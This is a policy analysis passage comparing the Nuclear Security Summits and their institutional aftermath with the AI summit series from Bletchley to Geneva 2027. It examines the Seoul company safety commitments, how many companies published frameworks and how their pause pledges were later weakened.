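Formal agreements on military material have not lasted either. The agreement between Russia and the United States on surplus weapons plutonium set exact quantities and disposal methods, unlike anything the summits produced. Russia suspended it in 2016, after the dispute over the American method, and formally left it in October 2025. Under the agreement, Russia had promised not to use 25 tonnes of plutonium from weapons for military purposes again. SIPRI thinks a Russian law of October 2025 may have cancelled this promise.

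The United States had also changed course in May 2025, when it ended its programme to dilute and dispose of surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry. France has said it will make new weapons, as needed, from material it recovered when it reduced its arsenal in the 1990s.

A 1997 agreement lets American inspectors monitor about 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium. IPFM believes the agreement was still in force at the start of 2025 but doubts that any inspections are taking place.

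## The planned ending in 2016 and what the standing institutions did next

The leaders who met in Washington on 1 April 2016 announced the end of the summits "in this format" in their communiqué, the Obama administration's *Joint Statement—Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communique* (2016). They left an action plan for each of five existing organisations and asked a new Contact Group of senior officials to follow up the pledges. Ten years later, the IAEA trains more people than ever, but the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism has stopped meeting and the Contact Group has almost disappeared.

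### Why the leaders stopped

The Americans had designed the summits to strengthen existing nuclear security bodies, and a permanent series would have competed with them. Leaders and their staff were also tired, and Holgate writes in the volume by Kutchesfahani and colleagues that "summit fatigue" clearly drove the decision to end the series. Obama, whose invitation had drawn many of the leaders, would leave office in January 2017.

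The easiest work was also done. Two months after the last summit, Malin and Roth wrote that the meetings had often picked "low-hanging fruit". Belarus and South Africa still had hundreds of kilograms of HEU and political reasons to keep it, and some reactor conversions, especially in Russia, faced technical problems, so a fifth summit would have had fewer successes to announce.

The leaders left a way to resume the summits. In the Obama administration's *Joint Statement on Sustaining Action To Strengthen Global Nuclear Security* (2016), which established the Contact Group, 39 states agreed that the group could recommend future summits. At his closing news conference, Obama thanked the people of Washington for putting up with more than fifty motorcades and promised not to hold another summit "in another 6 years".

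He also told reporters that states had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of HEU and plutonium from over fifty facilities in thirty countries. That is more than twice the 1,500 kilograms that Cann and colleagues had reported nine days earlier. Part of the gap may be material that states had secured but not eliminated.

Some supporters worried about what would be lost when the summits ended. A week before the last meeting, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Cooperation After Summits at Risk* (2016) warned that governments might stop making regular pledges and reporting on them. The association's experts considered this method one of the summits' main results and noted that negotiators at the Paris climate conference had adapted it. NTI asked who would track progress and hold states to their commitments after the last summit. The leaders responded to these concerns with the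 action plans and the Contact Group.

### What the action plans achieved

Few experts expected much from the voluntary plans. Malin and Roth thought the plans did little to strengthen the system. Pomper (2016), in *After NSS glamour, sustainability questions linger*, judged that they largely restated what the organisations already intended to do. This makes the results hard to assess, because an organisation could fulfil much of its plan by continuing as before.

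The plan for the **United Nations** called for more help to states in carrying out Resolution 1540 and for a high-level meeting in 2017 on the convention against nuclear terrorism. The Security Council passed a further resolution in 2016 that encouraged states to ask for help. In December 2017, ten years after the convention took effect, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime hosted a meeting where governments compared how they had written it into national law. The office also checks national legislation against the treaties when a government asks, according to a 2018 review of the five plans by Kutchesfahani and colleagues.

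**Interpol** was to share information on nuclear smuggling with police forces, support cross-border investigations and run exercises. By 2018 it was working with police at airports and seaports, analysing trafficking trends and running a project to improve detection in Ukraine, Jordan, Mexico, Colombia and Peru. It remains active in the field. The UN's *Information Note* (2025) lists Interpol among the participants in an IAEA meeting in May 2025 to exchange information with UN offices and European agencies.

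The Global Partnership, a donors' group that began in the G8, promised to raise money, recruit members and match donors with countries that needed help. By 2018 it had 29 members, which had paid for training, better protection at nuclear sites and the security of radioactive sources. The other G8 members had expelled Russia in 2014, so the Partnership did not need Russian consent when relations collapsed later.

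The IAEA had the most to do. In the first two years after the 2016 summit, it produced ten new online courses and ran workshops on threat assessment and on crime scenes with radioactive material. Three countries received peer reviews, and ten more requested them for 2017 and 2018. The pandemic then stopped the reviews. According to *Recalibrating the Path to Nuclear Security* (Roth, 2024), Japan was the only country with weapons-usable material that had a review scheduled as of May 2024.

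Training has grown faster. The IAEA opened its own centre for nuclear security training in October 2023 and had held 28 events there by the following May (IAEA, 2024). About a year later, the IAEA (2025) told the UN committee on Resolution 1540 that the centre had trained over a thousand experts from 114 countries, more than twice as many countries as ever attended a summit.

The agency is also revising four of its basic guidance documents, according to *Chair's report* (2025), a summary from the nuclear transport industry body WNTI. South Africa, which had resisted American pressure at the summits over its uranium, joined the committee that oversees these documents.

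None of this gave the IAEA more authority. It still deals only with civilian material and cannot require any state to act. It also relies on voluntary contributions for most of its nuclear security work. In a statement to the agency's board in March 2026, the European Union assured it of full support for the programme (EU, 2026), but such support has to be renewed year after year.

### The Global Initiative after 2022

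The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism was the only recipient that Russia and the United States led together, and for several years it was among the most active. It held more than ten exercises and workshops in the two years after the last summit. In one, Romania and Interpol practised cooperation between police and nuclear experts, and in another, Mexico rehearsed investigating a radiological attack. The initiative also held full meetings in Tokyo in 2017 and Buenos Aires in 2019, and its membership reached 90.

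Russia continued to support the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT) after boycotting the 2016 summit. In June 2019, President Putin sent its members a message praising their work "despite a difficult global situation" (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *President Putin Affirms Importance of GICNT*, 2019).

In 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Initiative announced a pause in all official meetings "until further notice". NTI's *Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism (GICNT)* quotes the notice and lists no activity after it. NTI (2025) explains that Russia and the United States could no longer lead the group together. The new Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism has replaced the Initiative.

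CSIS had concluded from the earlier history that shared leadership protects cooperation from bad relations. This held for eight years after the annexation of Crimea, but the arrangement also let either co-chair stop the whole organisation. Even admitting a new member required both to agree. With a single or rotating chair, the other members could have continued under the old name.

The Initiative's suspension weakened the response to a theft more than the protection of the sites where nuclear material is kept, because its exercises mostly taught governments how to detect smuggled material, trace it and respond to an attack. Malin and Roth had complained in 2016 that the Initiative did not work on preventing theft.

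### The Contact Group

The Contact Group was supposed to replace the sherpas' network. Its members would meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference, look for new threats and assess whether states were keeping their summit pledges. They would also stay in touch with industry and outside experts. Any country that shared these aims could join by writing to the convener, a role that rotated among member states. Canada held it first and then Jordan, with Hungary and Argentina due to follow.

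In October 2016 Canada asked the IAEA to publish the group's principles so that governments outside the summits could find them. The IAEA's *Communication Dated 24 October 2016 Received From the Permanent Mission of Canada* (2016) lists forty members, one more than in April because Israel had joined. All forty had taken part in the summits. Thirteen other summit states had not joined, including Russia, Pakistan, Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, so the group began without most of the governments that had been hardest to persuade.

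Holgate expected the group to drive work on all five action plans, but she foresaw trouble finding the right mix of former sherpas, ambassadors and newcomers. Malin and Roth worried that forty or more varied members could not have a serious discussion. They suggested a small executive committee of the former summit hosts, plus Russia if it wanted to join.

By 2020 the group was "floundering as it searched for new leadership", in Roth's words. NTI called it "moribund" in August 2025, so it probably no longer meets every year as its founders intended.

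The founding statement gives the group no staff, budget or dates by which members must report. A country that convened the group had to volunteer its own diplomats for a job with little public reward. The group's members had the same pledges to follow up on as the sherpas, but no leader was waiting to announce the results.

### Four meetings of ministers at the IAEA

Supporters of the summits placed their greatest hopes in the IAEA's ministerial conferences on nuclear security. These are open to all member states, so none can complain of being left out. The table's figures for ministers come from Roth for the first three meetings and from the IAEA's *Co-Presidents’ Report* (2024) for the last.

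| Date | Ministers | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | 34 | Declaration by consensus |
| December 2016 | 47 | Declaration by consensus |
| February 2020 | 53 | Declaration by consensus |
| May 2024 | 17, and 21 vice-ministers | No declaration; statement by the two co-presidents |

The first declaration urged states to join the treaties and support the IAEA, but disputes within the agency kept specific commitments out of the text. Before the 2016 conference, American diplomats spent months trying to persuade countries to bring pledges, as they had to the summits. Some countries promised to improve security or eliminate material, but Holgate writes that the American goal went largely unmet.

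CSIS blamed the weak declaration of 2016 on governments that had not been invited to the summits. But according to Holgate, then the American ambassador in Vienna, the argument was mostly among countries that had been active at the summits, and they repeated their familiar positions on money, military material and disarmament. She also mentions Russian efforts to undermine anything that looked like a legacy of the summits.

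The two accounts could both be partly right. But if the summit states were divided, the choice of which states to invite explains less than CSIS thought. Holgate concludes in The Foreign Service Journal that the organisers had expected diplomats in Vienna to reflect what their leaders had agreed, and that the diplomats did not.

The 2020 conference drew the most ministers, though Roth found that it lacked the political weight of the summits and produced fewer commitments. In 2024 the ministers could not agree on a final text, although governments had negotiated a draft for months. According to diplomats who took part, Iran objected to wording that promoted gender diversity. Such wording had first appeared in the declaration that governments adopted by consensus in 2020. The IAEA's report does not mention Iran and records only that "consensus was not achieved".

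Davenport (2024) reports in *States Discuss Nuclear Security at IAEA* that the co-presidents, Australia and Kazakhstan, issued the draft declaration as their own statement, which most participating states endorsed. Roth describes the statement as more ambitious than a consensus would have allowed, and he advises later conferences to consider giving up consensus for a stronger text. But if Davenport is right that the statement was simply the draft, losing the consensus gained little.

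The co-presidents' statement did contain a new point, that attacks or threats of attack on peaceful nuclear facilities could compromise nuclear security. Earlier declarations had emphasised terrorists and other non-state attackers, but in 2022 Russia had occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. The statement encourages states to reduce civilian HEU but, like its predecessors, has no similar goal for plutonium. It also supports another conference in 2028.

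The drop in attendees' rank was at least as significant as the lost declaration. Only 38 senior politicians attended, including vice-ministers, compared with 53 ministers alone four years earlier. For the first time in at least a decade, the United States did not send a cabinet member. The meetings are also further apart, since summit leaders faced a deadline every two years and the IAEA's ministers now meet every four.

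### What lasted and what faded

The most durable results of the summits are those that needed no further effort. The uranium removed from Ukraine, Mexico and Vietnam has not gone back. The amended Convention remains in force and has gained parties since 2016. Some ideas have also taken hold. NTI notes that governments now generally accept that nuclear security has to include protection against cyberattack, an idea that important countries once resisted.

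Training has lasted as well, although the centres that states opened during the summits need money every year.

Removals of weapons-usable material have slowed sharply. The number of countries with such material was down to 22 by July 2018, and Holgate still gives that figure in her 2026 article. Unless she repeated an old figure, the total has not fallen in eight years. The US deputy energy secretary told the 2024 conference that his country had helped to dispose of 160 kilograms abroad since the previous conference. That is about 40 kilograms a year, compared with an average of roughly 250 during the summits. The comparison is rough because the earlier figure includes work that other countries did without American help, the pandemic fell in the later period, and there was less material left to remove.

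Holgate writes that the world's holdings of nuclear material are still increasing. This is true of separated plutonium. The world's HEU has probably decreased since 2014, although the uncertainty in the estimates is larger than the apparent decline.

NTI's Nuclear Security Index, which has compared countries since 2012, also recorded a decline. The 2020 edition found that political attention had waned. By the 2023 edition, half of the countries with weapons-usable material, or about eleven, had regressed on measures that reassure other states about their security. These measures are separate from physical protection, so a country could score worse without its sites becoming easier to rob, but outsiders can now see less of what these governments do. The suspension of peer reviews during the pandemic may account for some of the decline.

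Public reporting has also suffered. Most summit participants had written progress reports, but at the 2024 conference 99 delegations gave national statements instead. Some included real news, such as Kazakhstan's conversion of a research reactor to low-enriched fuel. But governments giving these statements do not have to report on what they promised last time.

New joint pledges have become rare and weak. Countries signed up to only a handful of joint initiatives in 2024. Belgium and the United States announced a new version of their 2016 pledge on staff who might help thieves, but it still does not commit signatories to any specific measure. Roth thinks many older commitments have faded too, such as the 2014 implementation pledge.

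### Holgate's assessment and the more favourable ones

In 2026, Holgate judged that many of the summits' 935 commitments were irreversible and still reduced the danger. But she also found that attention had "undeniably waned" around the world, that national leaders had not given the work the resources it deserved, and that attempts to bring the summits' "culture of deliverables" into the IAEA conferences had failed.

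The IAEA's more positive *Securing Our Future* (2024) treats the attendance of over 2,000 people from 142 countries as a sign of agreement that nuclear security is an essential part of peaceful nuclear technology. In *IAEA Ministerial Conference on Nuclear Security (ICONS 2024) Statement of India* (Kumaran, 2024), India's ambassador called the conference "an excellent platform" for exchanging views. Even Roth, who is disappointed by the lack of urgency, calls these conferences indispensable because no other forum brings senior officials from all countries together on the subject.

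Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides measure different things. The IAEA counts people, countries and courses, and by those measures nuclear security work reaches further than it did in 2016. Holgate looks for decisions that only a government can take, such as giving up material or accepting a stricter rule. There have been few of those since the summits ended, and the IAEA's figures are consistent with her view. The agency also has a reason to present its own conference as a success, and Holgate has a reason to think well of the summits she organised.

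### Whether more summits would have survived the break with Russia

If leaders had kept to the two-year schedule, they would have met again in the spring of 2018, 2020 and 2022. They would probably have cancelled the 2020 meeting because of the pandemic. The 2022 meeting would have fallen within weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

A summit in 2018 could have gone ahead without Russia, as the 2016 summit did. The bigger problem was finding a host with Obama's interest in the subject. In June 2016 India promised to host a 2018 summit on terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, but it never took place. Malin and Roth had proposed an alternative, a leaders' meeting on nuclear security beside the G20 about once every four years. This would have kept leaders, including Russia's, discussing the subject without the cost of a separate summit.

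The war in Ukraine would have dominated any summit held after 2022. At the IAEA's 2024 conference in Vienna, 54 delegations, well under half of the countries registered, backed a Ukrainian statement that Russia was endangering nuclear security, according to the Kyiv Independent's *54 delegations IAEA conference call to punish Russia*. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, sent a delegation to the same conference. The IAEA could host both sides because both countries are members and its staff run the event. A country hosting a summit would have had to decide whether to invite Putin, and some governments might have stayed away whatever it decided.

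The break with Russia explains only part of the decline. The Contact Group, which never included Russia, was already failing by 2020, and the index recorded weaker political attention that year, two years before the invasion. The Global Initiative, which Russia co-chaired, was still holding exercises in 2019. Further summits could not have saved the Initiative in 2022 or reopened Russian sites to American specialists. But they might have kept other governments making and reporting pledges for a few more years, if some leader had wanted to host them.

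## The AI summits measured against the same design

The AI summits have found hosts easily. Switzerland will hold the fifth in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates plans to hold the next in 2028. But the subject has changed with the host, and governments do not regularly report at one summit on what they promised at the last. The AI summits lack most of the preparation and follow-up that helped turn the nuclear summits' voluntary statements into national action. Their closest equivalent to a joint pledge came from companies.

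### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

Britain held the first AI summit in November 2023 to discuss the dangers of the most capable AI systems. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, says the organisers had three aims: firmer scientific knowledge of the risks, a place where companies could present their safety plans, and cooperation between governments on dangers that cross borders.

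Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. Eight companies also agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* records that governments agreed to support a scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who published an interim version in May 2024.

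South Korea held the second summit that month, with Britain as co-chair. The leaders added innovation and inclusivity to the aim of safety. Ten countries and the European Union joined the leaders' declaration (Australian government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). China did not sign it (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, 2025). The most important result was a set of safety commitments by sixteen companies.

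France renamed the third summit, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and focused mostly on innovation and investment. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. Sessions on company safety frameworks took place in hotels around Paris because the summit itself did not include them. RUSI also cites a report in The Times that the United States had demanded a final statement with no mention of existential risk, environmental effects or the United Nations. The United States then refused to sign anyway, though China did. Britain also refused, complaining that the text was unclear about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

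India held the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The summit's declaration, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade published in full as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), covers skills, energy use, scientific research and access to computing. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". Its one paragraph on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and technical solutions.

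No leading AI power refused to endorse the declaration this time. The embassy's list has 87 countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, plus the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. Other counts range from 88 endorsers in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) to 91 in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, probably because a few governments joined late. India's text won the widest support of the series, but it commits governments to almost nothing on AI safety, the subject for which Britain started the summits.

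Nine companies also signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists them as Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian firms. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems. The other commitment concerns testing models in more languages and cultural settings, according to IAPP's *Notes from Asia-Pacific region*. The five international firms had all signed the Seoul commitments, but the New Delhi commitments do not build on those. By contrast, eight of the fourteen joint pledges made at the 2014 nuclear summit updated earlier pledges.

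The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities, prosperity for all and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety is therefore back on the agenda, though the Swiss plans do not single out frontier AI or severe risks.

### Nine features compared

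| Feature | Nuclear Security Summits | AI summits |
|---|---|---|
| Champion | Barack Obama throughout | No single leader; Rishi Sunak, who began the series, left office in 2024 |
| Preparation between summits | Sherpas and their deputies negotiated for a year or more | Each host organises its own summit, with some help from the previous and next hosts |
| National pledges | Over 260 at the first three summits | No regular practice |
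| Pledges by subsets | Joint pledges by 3 to 39 states | Seoul Declaration; company commitments in Seoul and New Delhi |
| Who pledges | States | Mainly companies |
| Invitations | Organisers chose about fifty states | Host decides; 28 countries signed in 2023 and 87 endorsed in 2026 |
| Progress reports | Over 90 percent of participants in 2012 and 2014 | No regular reports by governments; outside groups track companies |
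| Stability of agenda | Nuclear terrorism throughout, with some additions | Safety, then innovation and investment, then development, with a mixed theme for 2027 |
| Planned end | 2016, with action plans for five institutions | None; hosts announced up to 2028 |

The lack of a single champion has harmed the AI summits' agenda more than their continuity. Sunak lost office about six weeks after the Seoul meeting, and the leaders who hosted the next two summits had other priorities. Still, the summits continued after governments changed in London and Washington, and after both countries refused to sign the Paris statement. The nuclear summits ended before Obama left office, so they never had to continue without him.

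Preparation for the AI summits is weaker than it was for the nuclear summits. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo published a week before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) described the meetings so far as an "improvised sequence". The meetings relied heavily on the host's ability to arrange a complex event and obtain commitments quickly. The memo also warned that later hosts might know less about advanced AI safety than the first ones did. These criticisms came partly from organisers of the earlier AI summits, who took part in a workshop that informed the memo.

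Hosts have since begun to plan further ahead. Switzerland worked closely with India on its offer to host the 2027 summit, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the New Delhi summit settled the choice. Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028* reported that the Emirates will be a partner for the Geneva summit before hosting their own. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* describes a first consultation on 1 April 2026, almost fifteen months before the summit. That is nearly as much lead time as the sherpas had when they first met to prepare the Hague summit.

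However, the sherpas had authority within their own governments, whereas Switzerland has so far announced only preparatory events open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Its delegate for the summit, the physicist Fabiola Gianotti, knows how to manage a large international organisation because she used to run the particle physics laboratory CERN, but she cannot make another country's ministries prepare a pledge.

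The Swiss government expects the main event of the 2027 Geneva AI summit to cost about six million francs and will accept sponsors. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) promises that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political results. This matters because AI companies could sponsor a summit that ought to examine their own commitments.

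The AI summits fall furthest short on national pledges. Some governments acted around the early summits, and Velasco and colleagues count the British and American AI safety institutes among the results. But leaders do not expect one another to arrive with a specific action to announce, whereas at the nuclear summits they did from 2010 onwards. Without a list of national pledges, nobody can work out how many were kept.

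Unlike a nuclear summit communiqué, an AI summit declaration does not need consensus and goes ahead with whichever governments endorse it. The United States and Britain could therefore decline to endorse the Paris statement without stopping the others, but it lost much of its value without the two countries that, by Ó hÉigeartaigh's estimate, host most of the leading companies trying to build human-level AI.

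ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports that many participants in the April consultation were frustrated with summits that agree on principles but do not carry them out, and wanted the 2027 meeting to go beyond declarations. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister in charge, has said he wants what NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* calls "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, but he has not yet explained what these would be.

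### What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 resemble a joint pledge because a group volunteered to do more than the general declaration required, and others could join later. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. The first sixteen signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. Four more had joined by February 2025.

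Each company undertook to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit. The framework had to do three main things:

1. Set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless the company reduced it.
2. Explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds.
3. Describe what the company would do if a model reached a threshold.

In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. A note to the text adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

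This pledge improved on the one 35 states made in The Hague by setting a deadline and requiring a document that anyone could look for. But it was just as loose about outside checks, since the companies only had to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and others took part in assessing whether they kept to their frameworks. Each company also set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate".

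### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, has kept the clearest record of what followed. An early, undated version of its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven published frameworks, one of them a draft. NVIDIA then published the twelfth. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) counts twelve in May 2025, a year after the Seoul summit, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counts twelve in December.

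Ten of the sixteen original signatories and two of the four that joined later had published a framework. METR's later list names six companies that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by November 2025.

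After one year, states had completed about 60 percent of their 2010 nuclear pledges, and the same share of companies, twelve of twenty, had published a framework. After two years the states had reached about 80 percent, with a second summit as their deadline, but the company total did not change between May and December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework more than two years after signing. The comparison is rough, since some nuclear pledges were much easier to keep than others, but it fits what happened at the AI summits. The French hosts did not make the Seoul promise a main subject in Paris, and the Indian hosts obtained new promises about something else.

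As with the nuclear pledges, some of this work predates the summit. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind had one before the Seoul meeting. The summit can account for at most nine of the twelve, and some of those companies might have followed the first three anyway. Velasco and colleagues argue that the meetings also strengthened the safety teams inside companies, much as the nuclear summits helped officials who already wanted a removal approved. That is plausible, but their memo gives no example.

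The British government gave the companies some help with the task. Its AI institute published *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, in which Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson collected advice on how to identify risks, reduce them and assign responsibility.

### What the frameworks contain

Not every published framework included the central promise made at Seoul. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found conditions for halting a model's release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only six frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, had both. So fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had put both halves of that promise into a published policy. Three frameworks had no capability thresholds of the kind METR was looking for.

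*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, assessed the same twelve documents against 65 criteria based on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though the researchers allow that this may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious finding is that vague wording makes it hard to predict what a company would do or to tell whether it has kept its word. The same problem made it impossible to tell whether states had met "the intent" of the IAEA's guidance.

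Outsiders also struggle to check whether a company follows its own rules. By May 2025 Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, lists the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as "substantially implemented", but Anthropic's listing is based on the company's own answer to a survey. The national progress reports to the nuclear summits had the same weakness, since governments reported on themselves.

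The institute's independent panel of seven experts also graded the safety frameworks of nine companies. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-. Z.ai and Mistral, which signed in Seoul but did not publish, received a D- and an F, the same two grades as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which never signed.

### How later revisions weakened the promise to stop

The companies can rewrite their frameworks whenever they like. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approaches a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks included both halting conditions in December 2025. The institute's index did not rate the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

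Anthropic has revised its policy most visibly. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions between September 2023 and May 2025, and five more since February 2026. The institute's reviewers want Anthropic to reverse the change it made to its pause commitment in the first of those five.

It is debatable whether such changes break the Seoul commitments. The text allows a company's approach to "evolve" as the science develops if the company publicly explains its reasons, and a company could say it has done so. But the promise not to develop or deploy an intolerably dangerous model has no exception for when a competitor carries on. A company that makes its pause conditional on its rivals has therefore abandoned part of that promise, although it followed the procedure for changing its approach.

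Some revisions strengthened the frameworks. Google DeepMind's now covers manipulation and the company's internal use of models, and Anthropic has committed to outside audits. The reviewers still found too few measurable thresholds, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule the company's safety advisory group.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of a slowdown in 2026, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The institute observes that all these statements depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others can verify. None offered to stop first. Companies in two rival countries could hardly arrange a simultaneous stop without their governments. The summit might have brought those governments together on the subject, but its 2026 declaration did not mention a slowdown.

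Legislators have done more than later summits to follow up the Seoul promise. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, according to METR's comparison. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains similar commitments, and Velasco and colleagues say it built on what companies had promised at the summits. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. The voluntary frameworks gave lawmakers a model to copy without a decision by any later summit, and this may be the most durable result of Seoul.

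### Who could take over the work

The AI summits have no equivalent of the five nuclear action plans, though three sets of institutions could take over parts of the work.

The first is the network of government institutes that test advanced models. The Seoul Declaration called for the network to grow, and the United States chaired it in early 2025. Britain has since renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute remains active, and in September 2026 it reported on tests of an OpenAI model before the model's release, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The New Delhi declaration does not mention the network. The "International Network of AI for Science Institutions" that it welcomes is a separate body for sharing research capacity.

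The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley has lasted better. Bengio's team released an interim version for Seoul and the first full edition shortly before the Paris summit, where the organisers put discussion of it in a back room. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) came out in February, the same month as the New Delhi meeting. Its bibliography includes company frameworks and several outside assessments of them, so the report could regularly summarise for governments whether the Seoul promises are working. But no company is obliged to respond to it, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention it.

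The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of forty experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that the dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026, with several thousand people from more than 170 countries. No government can complain that it was not invited, as some did at the IAEA about the nuclear summits' texts. But if the United States did insist on keeping the United Nations out of the Paris statement, it is unlikely to let a UN forum set rules for its companies. The panel's work also overlaps with Bengio's report, so governments may eventually have to decide whether to support both.

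### The agreements of September 2026

The two most notable recent agreements on advanced AI came from outside the summit series. On 25 September 2026, after President Donald Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

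Four days later, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments, which did not require an auditor, so the accord as written goes further on outside checks.

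Both agreements cover matters that Britain had wanted the summits to handle. They also resemble what Ó hÉigeartaigh recommended after Paris. He argued that severe risks should be handled in separate, narrower channels because a summit about everything would produce weak results. But the agreements involve fewer governments and companies than the summits do. The accord has no European or Chinese signatory, and Britain is not part of the dialogue between the United States and China. The next exchange in that dialogue is due by November 2026, seven months before the Geneva summit.

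## How frontier AI differs from nuclear material as a subject for summits

The AI summits could copy every procedure of the nuclear series, from sherpas to progress reports, and still achieve less. Uranium suited voluntary pledges unusually well because a government could weigh it and ship it away, usually without giving up much. Frontier AI lacks most of these advantages, although protecting AI models from theft is fairly similar to guarding uranium.

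### What scholars have compared

Many scholars compare AI with nuclear technology, but they rarely discuss the summits. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. These works cover the years around the first atomic bomb, cold-war strategy, international treaties and agencies, and the regulation of reactor safety. Many consider the IAEA as a model. Going by Hatz's descriptions, none focuses on the Nuclear Security Summits.

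Other work has the same gap. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies the IAEA, the START arms treaties, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and an export-control group. Even the memo on AI summits by Velasco and colleagues takes its models from bodies such as the G7, the G20 and the UN climate conferences. CSIS said in 2018 that little work had drawn broader lessons from how the nuclear summits were designed.

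Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, responds to OpenAI's suggestion that AI may need an agency like the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, say the comparison with nuclear governance distorts the debate about regulation. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. Hatz also cites Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, among those who stress that AI has uses across the economy and that private firms do much of the research.

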